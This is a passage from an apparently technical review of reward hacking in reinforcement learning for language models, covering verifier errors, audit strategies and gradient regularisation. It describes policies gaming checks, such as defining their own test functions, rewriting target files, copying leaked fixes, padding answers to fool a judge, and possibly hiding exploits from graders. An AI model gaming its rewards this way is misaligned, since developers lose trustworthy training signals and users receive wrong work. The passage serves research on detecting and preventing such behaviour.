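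An expert's verdict on a summary covers only that summary, and the policy writes new ones at every step. Agnihotri and Kapoor's 100-step run scored 25,600 responses. At five minutes each, labelling all of them would take over 2,100 hours, compared with about 85 hours for their 1,024 calibration labels. Their experiment shows that a calibrated judge can work nearly as well as an answer key. It doesn't show that calibration is the best use of 1,024 labels, because they didn't compare it with fine-tuning the policy on the labelled responses that were correct.

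## Auditing a fraction of responses during training

Labels collected to calibrate a judge cover responses that the policy wrote before training, and every update changes what it writes. An *audit* is a verified label for a response produced during training. Checking every response with an expert or a full test suite usually costs too much, so a developer must decide which responses to audit and what to do with the reward when an audited response is wrong.

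### What the training record cannot show

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, analysed reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automated check supplies the reward. Their check is fixed and either accepts or rejects each response. They assume that it accepts every correct response, so its only mistakes are *accepted errors*, wrong responses that it passes. Let $p$ be the probability that the check accepts a response and $q$ the share of accepted responses that are wrong. The policy's accuracy is then $p(1-q)$.

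Training raises $p$, but the reward doesn't depend on $q$. If $p$ rises from 0.50 to 0.60 while $q$ rises from 0.2 to 0.4, the average reward goes up by 10 points and accuracy falls from 40% to 36%.

Whether $q$ grows depends on how the three kinds of response share the policy's parameters. Let $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probability of a correct response, an accepted error and a rejected response. Each one points in the direction that makes its kind more likely. With exact gradients and very small steps, the share of accepted errors grows exactly when

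$$(s_H-s_G)\cdot(s_G-s_N)+q\,\lVert s_H-s_G\rVert^2>0$$

The second term is never negative. Accepted errors supply a share $q$ of the reward signal, so training favours them more strongly as they become more common. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that favour correct responses over rejected ones favour accepted errors even more, which might happen if learning the required format helps a shortcut more than a real solution.

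In the simplest case, a policy chooses among one correct response, one accepted error and one rejected response, with a separate parameter for each. The log-odds of the error against the correct response then change at the rate $(1-p)(p_H-p_G)$, where $p_H$ is the probability of the error and $p_G$ is the probability of the correct response. Whichever of the two starts out more likely therefore gains on the other. For example, an error that starts at 30% gains on a correct response that starts at 20%. Large networks share parameters between responses, so they may not follow this pattern.

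A developer can't, in general, detect accepted errors from the training record, which contains the prompts, responses, verdicts and gradients. The same run could happen in a world where every accepted response is correct or in one where some are wrong. The check returns the same verdicts in both worlds, so with the same random seed the two records are identical, and an alarm computed from the record goes off in both or in neither. The same reasoning underlies the proof that the scores from a panel of judges can't reveal an error the judges share.

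Moya and colleagues prove that no correction computed from the record alone, including regularisation, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. Suppose the check accepts responses A and B, and only one of them is correct. Making A less likely helps if A is wrong but does harm if A is correct. The result concerns guarantees that hold whichever accepted responses are wrong. A developer who knows that a lone opening brace can't be an answer has information from outside the record, so the result doesn't rule out a correction that uses it.

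### Projected audit correction

Moya and colleagues use audits to supply the missing information. Let $g$ be the gradient of the average reward and $h$ the gradient of the probability of an accepted error, estimated from the audited responses. Their *projected audit correction* adds the following term to the update:

$$u=-\lambda\left(h-\frac{g\cdot h}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

The bracket removes the part of $h$ that lies along $g$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Because $u$ is perpendicular to $g$, it doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate rises at that moment. Every accepted response is either correct or wrong, so any probability that the correction removes from accepted errors goes to correct responses.

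For example, a policy with two parameters might have a gradient of $h=(1,2)$ for accepted errors and $(2,-2)$ for correct responses. The reward gradient $g$ is their sum, $(3,0)$. An ordinary step along $g$ raises accepted errors at a rate of 3 and correct responses at a rate of 6. The part of $h$ perpendicular to $g$ is $(0,2)$, and subtracting it with $\lambda=1$ changes the step to $(3,-2)$. Accepted errors now fall at a rate of 1 and correct responses rise at a rate of 10, while acceptance still rises at a rate of 9. In this example, accepted errors fall only if $\lambda>0.75$.

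If the developer audits only some responses, an *inverse-propensity correction* accounts for the unaudited ones by dividing each audited error's contribution by its probability of being audited. An error with a 25% chance of being audited therefore counts four times. This makes the estimate of $h$ right on average, but it is noisy when the probabilities are small.

The guarantee assumes exact gradients, audits that cover all the errors the policy produces, and a correction that stays strong enough throughout. Partial audits can suffice if the errors they find point in roughly the same direction as the rest.

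The first experiments used contextual bandits, one-step decision problems, with a fixed check. When half of the accepted responses were wrong at the start, accuracy fell throughout training. When 30% were wrong, accuracy rose and then fell, and when 10% were wrong, both accuracy and reward improved. With a neural policy, the projected correction reduced accepted errors and raised accuracy. Subtracting $h$ without the projection at first reduced both accepted errors and accuracy. Gradient regularisation, a penalty on the size of the policy gradient, did not stop errors from rising.

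The researchers also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The check was a program that looked only at the last two digits. Every prompt contained a hint that was right in those two digits and wrong before them, so the check accepted responses that copied the hint, even though they were wrong. After 20 rounds of plain GRPO, the check accepted 99.4% of the policy's responses on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, accuracy reached 97.2% when the researchers audited every accepted response and 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them. These are averages over five seeds.

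The task favoured the method because it had one planted shortcut and an exact audit. In a later test on a 3-billion-parameter policy, described below, the original rule made the policy collapse within one step. An adapted version left accepted errors at 64.8% of responses, while the same correction without the projection left 15.2%. This is a reason to test the correction before relying on it in a full training run, but it doesn't refute the theorem, because the adaptation changed how the projection works and the comparison used one seed.

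### Where an audit has the most effect

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, changed rewards instead of gradients. They trained the policy against a weak check that it could exploit and kept a strong check for audits. Both checks were programs. A response receives reward $a$ (3.5 in their main setting) if the weak check accepts it and $b$ (0.5) if it is well formed but fails. The developer chooses which accepted responses to send to the strong check and what reward to give those that fail it.

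GRPO makes the first choice matter because a response's advantage depends on the rest of its group. Suppose the weak check accepts $k$ of $K$ responses. An accepted response scores $(a-b)(K-k)/K$ above the group's mean, and the sample standard deviation is $(a-b)\sqrt{k(K-k)/(K(K-1))}$. Dividing one by the other gives its advantage:

$$A=\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

In a group of 16, an uncaught error has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only accepted response, about 1.68 if four are accepted and 0.56 if twelve are. If all the accepted responses are errors, their advantages add up to 6.7 whether there are four or twelve, so auditing the group with four removes the same total advantage with a third as many labels.

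### Why a caught error needs a penalty

A developer would naturally give a caught error the reward $b$, like any other failure. In a group of 16 responses with four accepted errors and twelve failures, the mean reward before an audit is 1.25, so the errors have centred advantages of +2.25 and the failures -0.75. If an audit lowers the reward for all four errors to $b = 0.5$, every reward in the group is equal and the update is zero. The audit therefore stops this group from reinforcing the errors but doesn't teach the policy to avoid them.

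Li and colleagues instead give a caught error the *reflected penalty*, $2b-a$, which is as far below $b$ as $a$ is above it. Here it is -2.5. The mean reward becomes -0.25, giving the errors advantages of -2.25 and the failures +0.75, so the audit exactly reverses the original advantages. This also makes the twelve failed attempts more likely, although they are wrong too.

In a group that contains correct responses, even a reward of $b$ gives caught errors a negative advantage. With two correct responses, four caught errors and ten failures, the errors' centred advantage is -0.375 under $b$ and -2.625 under the reflected penalty. The difference matters most on hard prompts, where the only accepted responses may be errors.

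### The low-pass procedure

The resulting method, *low-pass budgeted audits*, works on each training batch as follows:

1. Run the weak check on every response and count the accepted responses, $k$, in each group.
2. Set the budget to a fixed fraction of all accepted responses in the batch.
3. Sort the groups that have at least one accepted response by $k$, lowest first, and break ties at random.
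4. Go down the list and send every accepted response in a group to the strong check, as long as the whole group fits into the remaining budget.
5. Audit the first group that doesn't fit with a probability equal to the remaining budget divided by its $k$, then stop.
6. Give each caught error the reward $2b-a$, leave the other rewards alone and compute the advantages.

Suppose a batch has five groups of 16 responses, with 1, 3, 4, 10 and 12 accepted, 30 in total, and the budget is a third of these, or 10 labels. The procedure audits the groups with 1, 3 and 4 accepted responses, which takes eight labels. Two labels remain, so it audits the group with 10 with probability 0.2. The expected number of labels is $8+0.2\times10=10$.

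Assuming all 30 accepted responses are errors, the advantage formula gives the total push towards them under different schemes. A negative total means the update makes errors less likely.

| Audits | Reward for a caught error | Expected total advantage of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | +30.7 |
| Each group with probability 1/3 | -2.5 | +10.2 |
| Low-pass | 0.5 | +12.7 |
| Low-pass | -2.5 | -5.3 |

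Only low-pass selection with the reflected penalty reverses the direction. Random auditing would have to cover more than half of the groups to reverse it, because each reversed group cancels only one unaudited group of the same size.

Li and colleagues prove that low-pass selection minimises this total among schemes that audit whole groups, choose groups only by $k$ and give every caught error the same reward. The proof assumes that a label is worth no more in a group with more accepted responses, which can fail when errors concentrate in such groups. They assessed 72 sets of responses from their two training environments, using two measures for each set. Low-pass selection was optimal in 123 of the 144 cases and very close to optimal in the others.

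### Results on LeetCode

The first environment used LeetCode programming problems. The policy, Qwen3-4B, could define its own `run_tests` function, which the weak check executed instead of the real tests. The strong check ran the real tests. Training started from a policy that already produced 24.2% accepted errors and continued for 40 steps, each with 16 prompts and 16 responses per prompt. The low-pass and random schemes audited 33% of the accepted responses, while some single comparisons audited eight groups per step. The table gives the share of accepted errors among all responses in the last ten steps.

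| Audits | Reward for a caught error | Seeds | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 | 53.4% |
| Low-pass | -2.5 | 3 | 0.0% to 0.2% |
| Whole groups in random order | -2.5 | 3 | 36.3% to 51.7% |
| Single responses at random | -2.5 | 3 | 45.6% to 55.8% |
| Eight lowest-pass groups | 0.5 | 1 | 46.4% |
| Eight lowest-pass groups | -2.5 | 1 | 0.04% |
| Every accepted response | 0.5 | 3 | 1.4% to 21.1% |
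| Every accepted response | -2.5 | 3 | 0.0% |

Low-pass audits removed accepted errors within about ten steps. They used 1,314 to 1,385 labels over the whole run, about half as many as the random schemes. They used fewer because their budget is a fraction of accepted responses and shrinks as errors disappear.

Even auditing every response didn't reliably remove the errors when a caught error only counted as a failure. One reason is that some responses solved the problem and also defined their own `run_tests`. These responses passed both checks, so the habit persisted. In the last ten steps, 84% to 95% of responses under random group order defined their own tests, compared with less than 0.4% under low-pass audits.

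On held-out problems, low-pass audits reduced accepted errors to between 0.1% and 0.3%, compared with 49% to 62% under random group order, but did not detectably change programming accuracy. The policy still failed the problems on which it would otherwise have exploited the judge, but it rarely exploited the judge on them.

### Unbiased corrections and their noise

In the second environment, Countdown-Code, Qwen2.5-3B had to write an arithmetic expression that reached a target using given numbers, along with a test of its own solution. It could pass the test by changing the target in its solution file. The strong check compared the expression with the original numbers and target. Training started at 25.4% accepted errors and ran for 40 steps, with 32 prompts and eight responses per prompt. The audit budget was 28% of accepted responses. With $a = 1.2$ and $b = 0.2$, the reflected penalty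 was $-0.8$.

This environment tested low-pass audits against methods that reproduce the effect of a full audit on average. The inverse-propensity version audits each accepted response with probability $\pi$ and gives a caught error the reward

$$a+\frac{c-a}{\pi}$$

where $c$ is the reward that a full audit would give. With $c=-0.8$ and $\pi=0.28$, a caught error receives -5.94. An uncaught one keeps 1.2, so the average is $0.28\times(-5.94)+0.72\times1.2=-0.8$, as intended.

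Auditing a fraction of responses stops working if training also divides advantages by the group's standard deviation. One very low reward inflates that deviation, so no advantage in a group of eight can fall below -2.47, however large the penalty. In a group with four errors and four failures, catching one error gives it an advantage of -2.42 but leaves the three uncaught errors at +0.59. Accepted errors stayed at 19.1% with the division and fell to 0.8% without it (one seed each).

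Sakib, Ahmed and Rahman proposed a correction that avoids this problem, as Li and colleagues describe it. It audits whole groups at random and adjusts the advantages after normalisation:

$$\hat A_i=A_i^{\text{weak}}+\frac{Z}{\pi}\left(A_i^{\text{full}}-A_i^{\text{weak}}\right)$$

Here $Z$ is 1 if the group is audited and 0 otherwise, and $\pi$ is the probability of an audit. In the same group of four errors and four failures, an error's advantage is +0.94 before an audit and -0.94 after a full one. At $\pi=0.28$, the corrected advantage is -5.75 if the group is audited and +0.94 if it isn't. The average is -0.94, but individual updates vary widely.

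The next table compares these methods on 1,000 held-out problems. Positive differences mean higher accuracy than low-pass audits at the same seed.

| Method | Seeds | Accepted errors, last ten steps | Accuracy against low-pass audits (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse-propensity rewards | 3 | below 1% | -6.1 to -11.8 |
| Corrected group advantages | 3 | 0.4% to 2.2% | -8.0 to -11.5 |
| Corrected group advantages, more audits for low-pass groups | 1 | 0.3% | -1.2 |
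| Full audit, reflected penalty | 3 | 0.1% in the first seed | -2.2 to +2.1 |
| Random group order, reflected penalty | 1 | 50.1% | -5.3 |

The unbiased methods suppressed accepted errors but ended 6 to 12 points lower in accuracy. The loss came from the randomness of the estimate and from where the audits fell. Their target didn't cause it, since an actual full audit did about as well as low-pass audits, which used 28% of its labels. Some of the inverse-propensity runs also produced answers too long to finish, but letting the policy complete them barely changed the gap. With three seeds, the evidence for the gap is fairly consistent but not overwhelming, and the test across seeds for inverse-propensity rewards gives p = 0.040.

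On LeetCode, the corrected group advantages did about as well as low-pass audits. But accuracy there hardly changed even when errors were widespread, so the comparison couldn't have revealed a large loss.

### The case for auditing groups with more passes

Sakib and colleagues recommend the opposite order, giving priority to groups with more accepted responses. They worked with fixed records of software engineering attempts and trained no policy. They wanted to estimate the training signal that a full audit would give, with as little variance as possible. A group with many accepted responses has more rewards that an audit could change.

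Li and colleagues want an update that suppresses errors, even if it differs from the full audit's update. This explains only part of the disagreement. When they chose audit probabilities to reduce the variance of Sakib and colleagues' correction, the probabilities also fell as the number of accepted responses rose. That version recovered most of the lost accuracy in Countdown-Code, but choosing its probabilities took 5,250 labels in addition to the 1,498 audits in the training run.

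The best order may therefore depend on how errors are spread across groups. None of the reported training runs audited high-pass groups first, but the training results favour auditing low-pass groups for a developer who wants to change a policy and not just measure it. A better practical rule may exist, because a selection rule with access to the true labels matched low-pass audits using 648 labels instead of 1,403.

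### Where the theory failed to predict training

Before a run, Li and colleagues could calculate the expected total advantage of accepted errors on about 1,000 prompts. They predicted that errors would fall below 2% if this total was negative and stay at 10% or more if it was positive. The prediction held in 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 for which they had recorded it in advance. They didn't compare this record with that of a simpler rule, and all the runs came from the same two environments.

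The sign of the total was more useful than its size. One adaptive scheme, which audited only part of each group, had a more negative total than low-pass audits. But when training started from a later LeetCode checkpoint with a 20% budget, the scheme ended with 47.8% accepted errors, compared with 31.3% for low-pass audits. When a scheme catches some errors in a group and misses similar ones, chance determines which are penalised, and this adds noise to the update. The researchers could not establish that this noise caused the failure.

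Low-pass audits also failed in that comparison, although a 20% budget had brought errors below 0.3% in two seeds when starting from the earlier checkpoint. This suggests that developers should start auditing early. Errors can spread into groups where nearly every response passes, and low-pass audits then target the wrong groups. In the LeetCode runs where a caught error received only $b$, the share of errors in groups with at least 12 accepted responses rose from about half to over 80%.

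An audit budget of 10% was too small from the start and left errors at 40% to 45%. Raising the penalty to -11.5 seemed to solve this, as errors fell to 2.0% around steps 16 to 20. But they rose to 10.2% by the end of the run. When training continued, they reached 44.9% within ten steps, although the theory had predicted they would stay below 10%. So a brief fall in accepted errors is not enough evidence to stop monitoring.

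### Xiaomi's account of its own audits

Few developers describe audits in large training runs. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on two of its models, describes them for coding agents, whose reward came mainly from program tests. A common exploit was to download a newer version of the software and copy the published fix. Before training, a separate agent searched each environment for such shortcuts, and the developers removed those it found until it could no longer exploit any of the environments.

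During training, Xiaomi audited records of the policy's attempts offline and used the findings to repair environments. For most coding tasks, a language-model grader also examined every group in which some attempts passed the tests and others failed. It could inspect the code and run further tests. When it confirmed that an attempt had relied on a leaked or external answer, it reset the reward to zero before GRPO computed the advantages. Xiaomi reports that the share of confirmed cases stayed below 2% throughout training for both models. Each step had about 25,000 attempts. Grading, which also assessed code quality, accounted for 12.7% of the reinforcement learning cost for the larger model.

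A reset to zero corresponds to $b$, not to the reflected penalty. *Groupwise Agentic Grading and Advantage Redistribution for Code Agent RL* (2026), which describes the grading method, treats confirmed exploits as ordinary failures and keeps only groups with at least one remaining success. It therefore drops any group whose only passing attempts were exploits, so these groups do nothing to discourage exploits.

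The share may have stayed low anyway because of the cleaned environments, the grader's coverage or training data that Xiaomi had added earlier to discourage such exploits. Xiaomi trained the smaller model on coding tasks with and without the grader that applies the reset. It compared pass rates, response lengths and code quality, but didn't report the share of exploits for either run, so the comparison can't separate these causes. The 2% also counts only exploits that the grader confirmed, so a policy that had learned to hide its exploits from the grader would have produced an equally low figure.

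### If the strong check makes mistakes

Li and colleagues assume that the strong check is reliable. False rejections would be especially harmful under their procedure, because low-pass groups often come from hard prompts, where the one accepted response in 16 may be a rare correct solution. If the strong check rejects that solution and the reflected penalty applies, its advantage changes from +3.75 to -3.75. If the check falsely rejects 10% of such solutions at random, their average advantage is still +3.0, so training would still reinforce them. But if it always rejects a particular solution method, the policy learns to avoid that method.

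False acceptances are harder to notice. A wrong response that passes both checks keeps its full reward, while the audits discourage the errors they catch. The policy can then shift from errors that only the weak check accepts to errors that both accept. Using one language model to audit another therefore requires evidence that they make different mistakes, which is uncommon even for models from different companies. A developer can send an expert a small sample of the responses that passed an audit to find errors that both checks missed.

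### From program checks to language-model judges

Both sets of experiments used programs as the weak check, and a judge differs from a program in important ways. A judge may reject many correct responses. Audits of accepted responses never find these, so total accuracy can fall even as the judge accepts fewer wrong responses. A judge that generally prefers padding may also accept nearly everything on every prompt, which puts its errors in high-pass groups from the start.

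Most judges give graded scores, so there is no single $a$ or $b$. Li and colleagues derive a version of the penalty that could be adapted to graded scores. It gives a caught error the reward $2\mu-r$, where $r$ is the error's original reward and $\mu$ is the mean reward of the other responses in the group. In the running example, the padded wrong answer scored 9 and the other three responses averaged 4.33, so the padded answer would receive -0.33. Its centred advantage would change from +3.5 to -3.5, and the correct solution's from -0.5 to +1.83. The arithmetic works for any scores, but the developer must first find every error in the group, and no reported experiment trained a policy this way.

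The labels would also take longer to obtain in practice. The strong checks in both environments were programs that took little compute, and the researchers limited their use for the experiment. If an expert needed five minutes per response, the 1,385 labels from one LeetCode run would take about 115 hours. The run used about 35 labels per step on average, and training would have to wait for them before each update.

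For code, a label on one response can also help check others. *TestJack* (2026), a method for auditing coding benchmarks, turns every confirmed failure into a new test and runs it on the other solutions to the same task, which takes far less work than a fresh audit. A developer could add such tests to the weak check during training. They would catch repeats of a known error, but Lyu and colleagues found that a policy that can't use one exploit may soon find another.

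Labels from low-pass audits, like other targeted labels, overstate the error rate, so a developer still needs a small random sample to measure it. In the first five LeetCode steps, 55% to 63% of low-pass labels revealed an error, compared with 44% to 46% for groups in random order. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) studied the measurement problem by simulating agents under an imperfect judge. Estimates based on labels from an earlier calibration set had an average error of 0.188 with 600 labels and 0.077 with 4,800. Labelling a random 12% of the new episodes, and using those labels to correct the judge's estimates for all of them, reduced the error to about 0.02.

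## Steering training towards flat optima

Unlike audits, regularisation needs no verified labels, because it only changes how training uses the scores the judge has already given. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues penalise the size of the policy gradient during training, a method called *gradient regularisation* (*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026). They argue that a policy that exploits its judge often sits on a sharp optimum, where a small change to the parameters would remove much of its reward. The penalty is meant to steer training to a *flat optimum*, where the same change would reduce the reward only slightly.

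Suppose one set of parameters earns an average judge score of 9, but a small change to the parameters could lower it to 5. Another set earns 8, and a change of the same size could lower it only to 7.5. Ordinary training favours the first set, while a method that optimises the worst score nearby favours the second. Choosing the second set improves the policy only if the first set's extra point came from an error by the judge, and the theory is meant to show that this is often the case.

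### From flat optima to accurate rewards

Let $F(\phi)$ be the average proxy reward of a policy with parameters $\phi$. The argument has three steps.

1. *Penalising the gradient favours flat optima.* The difference in $F$ between two nearby points is at most their distance times the largest gradient on the line between them. If the gradient is small throughout a region, the reward is therefore nearly constant there.
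2. *At a flat optimum, similar responses rarely get very different scores.* Changing the parameters slightly changes the responses slightly. If no such change costs much reward, the proxy reward can't be steep around the policy's typical response.
3. *Large score differences between similar responses are errors.* If true quality changes only gradually from one response to the next, two similar responses have similar quality. A proxy reward that separates them widely must be wrong about at least one of them.

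For the second step, Ackermann and colleagues assume that responses are points in a continuous space and that the policy samples them from a normal distribution around an average response. Let $D$ be the distance by which a small parameter change can shift that average, $\hat L$ the most reward that such a shift can cost, and $Z$ the policy's random deviation from the average. They also assume a limit $\beta$ on how quickly the slope of the proxy reward can change. The slope at the average response is then at most

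$$G=\frac{\hat L}{D}+\frac{\beta D}{2}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Z\rVert$$

If two responses within a distance $\delta$ of each other differ by more than $K$ points, at least one of them lies further than $(K/\delta-G)/\beta$ from the average. For example, with $D=1$, $\beta=0.1$, an average deviation of 1 and $K/\delta=0.5$, halving $\hat L$ from 0.2 to 0.1 lowers $G$ from 0.35 to 0.25. The region around the average that contains no such pairs then grows in radius from 1.5 to 2.5.

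The third step measures the proxy's errors with the *Bradley-Terry loss*, the usual training loss for reward models. It is the average of $-\log\sigma(\hat r(y^+)-\hat r(y^-))$ over pairs of preferred and rejected responses. If true quality changes by at most $L$ points per unit of distance, and $K>L\delta$, then the proxy's loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by at least

$$2\left(\sigma(K)-\sigma(L\delta)\right)^2 P$$

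where $P$ is the probability that two sampled responses lie within $\delta$ of each other but differ by more than $K$ in proxy reward. With $K=2$ and $L\delta=0.5$, the proxy predicts that people would choose one of the two at least 88% of the time, while the true figure is at most 62%. Each such pair adds at least 0.13 to the loss.

Given the assumptions, this result proves that a sharp proxy reward is inaccurate. It does not prove that a flat one is accurate, because a proxy reward can be smooth everywhere and still score the wrong responses higher.

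### What counts as a similar response

The assumptions are hard to apply to text. If distance is measured by the number of characters that differ, "The total is 42" and "The total is 43" are very close, yet only one may be correct. A judge that scores them 5 and 1 has then made no mistake, but under the theory the difference would count as an error.

Ackermann and colleagues prefer a distance based on meaning, perhaps measured in the policy's own internal activations. Two copies of a solution that differ only in their brackets would then be close, and a judge that strongly prefers one of them would be wrong. Many known exploits fit this pattern. But the answers 42 and 43 may well be close in the activations too, even when only one is correct. The smoothness assumption would hold if the distance always placed correct answers far from incorrect ones, but computing such a distance would require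 knowing which answers are correct. The researchers concede that correctness in reasoning tasks arguably jumps between right and wrong. The assumption is more plausible for summaries, where changing a phrase usually makes a small difference, although dropping a "not" can reverse the meaning.

The theorem's assumed limit on how quickly the proxy's slope can change is also doubtful. A judge that accepts a lone opening brace presumably rejects many strings that differ from it by one character. The method should be best at avoiding exploits with such abrupt jumps in reward, but the theorem assumes that these jumps do not occur.

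The first step also has a gap, because the gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, sharp or flat. The penalty therefore doesn't favour flat peaks over sharp ones once training has reached the top, and can only influence which peak training reaches. Given these gaps, the theory is a reason to try the method, but the case for using it rests on experiments.

### The update and its cost

The penalised objective is

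$$\max_\phi\;F(\phi)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\nabla F(\phi)\rVert^2$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. Differentiating the penalty exactly would require second derivatives, so Ackermann and colleagues estimate it from two ordinary gradients:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt, score them and compute the advantages. The experiments used Dr. GRPO with eight responses per prompt.
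2. Compute the policy gradient $g=\nabla F(\phi)$ and limit its length to 10.
3. Move the parameters a little way towards lower reward, to $\phi'=\phi-\varepsilon g$, with $\varepsilon=0.001$. Leave the input embeddings and the output layer unchanged.
4. Compute the gradient $g'$ at $\phi'$ with the same responses and scores, and limit its length in the same way.
5. Restore the original parameters and update them in the direction

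$$g+\frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon}\,(g'-g)$$

If the reward surface is nearly flat, $g'$ and $g$ are almost equal and the correction is close to zero. In the maths experiments, $\gamma$ and $\varepsilon$ were both 0.001, so the formula reduces to $g'$, and the policy was updated using the gradient at a slightly worse version of itself.

The method needs no extra responses or judge scores, and it made each training step about 1% longer. On eight GH200 processors, the penalty increased the policy update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, while generating the responses for one step took 7.4 seconds on average.

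Strictly, computing the second gradient requires fresh responses from the perturbed policy. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, reusing the old responses worked better, with a best result over four values of $\gamma$ of 58.4%, compared with 53.0% for fresh responses. Perturbing every parameter, including the embeddings, reached 53.6%. These comparisons are only weak evidence for the design, because each setting was run once and the result with reused responses went from 48.7% at one value of $\gamma$ to 58.4% at the next.

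### Reference resets as an indirect form

An older technique may produce a similar effect. With *reference resets*, the current policy replaces the KL penalty's reference model at regular intervals, every 200 updates in most of these experiments. Liu and colleagues introduced resets in 2025 to stop the KL penalty from overwhelming the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that resets also lead to flatter optima, because ordinary gradient descent drifts towards flatter regions once the reward has levelled off. Each interval therefore has to continue well past that point.

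They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. The proxy reward model was trained on about 278,000 comparisons labelled by an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model, which was also used for the final evaluation. While training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the researchers tracked the gradient norm, the largest drop in reward under 32 random parameter changes, and the reward model's loss on the policy's current responses. After each reset, the gradient norm jumped and the reward rose quickly. Once the reward levelled off, all three measures fell together.

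The next table gives the share of comparisons that the policy's summary won against a reference summary.

| Policy | KL penalty | KL penalty with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Weakening the KL penalty seems to explain only part of the benefit of resets. In theory, the best policy under a penalty of weight $\beta$ is proportional to the reference policy times $e^{\hat r/\beta}$. After $k$ intervals, the reward has entered the exponent $k$ times, which gives the same policy as a single run with weight $\beta/k$. In practice, weaker fixed penalties gave lower gold scores than resets. Lowering the weight on an equivalent schedule helped, but less than resets did. In one comparison, runs with and without resets reached about the same proxy reward after 1,200 steps, but the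 gold score was much higher with resets.

Resets therefore do more than weaken the penalty, but these results don't show that flatness is responsible. Ackermann and colleagues suggest that the schedule fell short because it doesn't hold the policy near the good region found in the previous interval. That explanation depends on the policy's location rather than on how flat the reward is around it. The gradient norm and the loss could both fall because the reward is levelling off.

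The main summarisation comparison did not include explicit gradient regularisation. In the design test above, which used the same task and policy, explicit regularisation scored 58.4%. If that figure measures the same win rate, explicit regularisation did worse on this task than a tuned KL penalty and much worse than resets.

### Results with a learned reward model

The direct comparison between explicit regularisation and its alternatives used AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano compared pairs of responses, and a reward model trained on its preferences supplied the reward. The table shows how often the trained policy's response beat a reference response.

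| Qwen2.5 policy | No regularisation | KL penalty | Resets | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 21.7% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 44.2% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

The researchers repeated the entire procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy three times, including training the reward model. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty each time, by 1.6 to 3.2 points. With the most accurate of the three reward models, resets beat gradient regularisation, 42.4% to 40.2%. This fits the idea that gradient regularisation matters most when the reward model is weak, but three reward models are too few to establish a trend.

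GPT-4.1 Nano also judged the final responses, so the win rates can't be used to detect any of its own preferences that the reward model learned. The researchers stopped each run early based on its win rate during training, but a developer with only the proxy reward would not know when to stop.

### Results with a language-model judge

The most relevant experiment used the grade-school problems in GSM8K. The judge, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, received the problem, the correct answer and the policy's response, and rated correctness from 1 to 5. The reward was this rating, rescaled to between 0 and 2, plus up to 3 points for following the required format. For comparison, the researchers also trained with an exact answer check in place of the judge. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

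| Regularisation | 0.5B policy, judge | 0.5B policy, exact check | 1.5B policy, judge | 1.5B policy, exact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7% | 52.1% | 1.9% | 72.9% |
| KL penalty | 24.2% | 44.2% | 55.5% | 72.4% |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0% | 56.2% | 67.8% | 75.7% |

Without regularisation, the policy began to write excess brackets and made-up HTML tags. The judge's scores rose sharply, while accuracy peaked early then declined. The 1.5-billion-parameter policy solved 37.5% of the problems before training and 1.9% afterwards.

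Gradient regularisation prevented most of this damage. It closed about 65% of the gap between the unregularised judge run and the unregularised run with an exact check at 0.5 billion parameters, and about 93% at 1.5 billion. With gradient regularisation, the smaller policy was still 15 points less accurate when trained with the judge than with the exact check, so the judge's errors still substantially reduced its accuracy. Ackermann and colleagues used "Prevents" in the title of the first version of their paper, from February 2026. The conference version's title uses "Mitigates", which describes these results better.

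The penalty also raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points when an exact program checked the answers. On MATH, a harder set of problems also scored by a program, it raised accuracy from 54.8% to 57.6%. There the unregularised policy kept improving on the easiest problems after step 250 but got worse on the harder ones, while the regularised policy improved on both. The penalty therefore has some benefits unrelated to a judge's errors. But the gains with the judge were much larger, which suggests that the penalty also reduced exploitation.

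The judge saw the correct answer, which made its task unusually easy. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about judges of summaries or essays, where no such answer exists. The policies were also tiny by current standards. The results for the 0.5-billion-parameter policy are averages over three seeds, but the 1.5-billion-parameter results appear to come from one run per method. The researchers did not tune the KL penalty or $\gamma$ for these problems, but they tried two learning rates with gradient regularisation.

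A stronger judge was about as effective as the penalty. Training the smaller policy with the penalty and the 1.5-billion-parameter judge took 84 minutes. Training it without the penalty but with a 4-billion-parameter judge took 88 minutes and reached similar accuracy. A developer who can run a stronger judge could combine it with the penalty.

### Other ways to seek flatness

*Sharpness-aware minimisation* has the same aim and optimises the worst result within a fixed distance of the current parameters. Kim, Lee and Yoon (2026), in *Flat-RLVR*, added it to GRPO to train policies with 1 to 3 billion parameters on maths problems scored by a program. They applied the extra gradient only every few updates, so training time hardly changed. After this training, random parameter changes to a Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B policy raised the training loss by an average of 0.06, compared with 0.44 after ordinary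 GRPO. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts rose from 64.8% to 67.3%, while single-attempt accuracy was about the same, at 15.2% and 15.6%.

Kim and colleagues wanted more varied solutions and did not test for exploitation. In their theory, flatness keeps rare correct responses from disappearing during training. But they define a correct response as one that the checker rewards. A faulty checker also rewards some wrong responses, so flatness could help preserve a rare exploit too.

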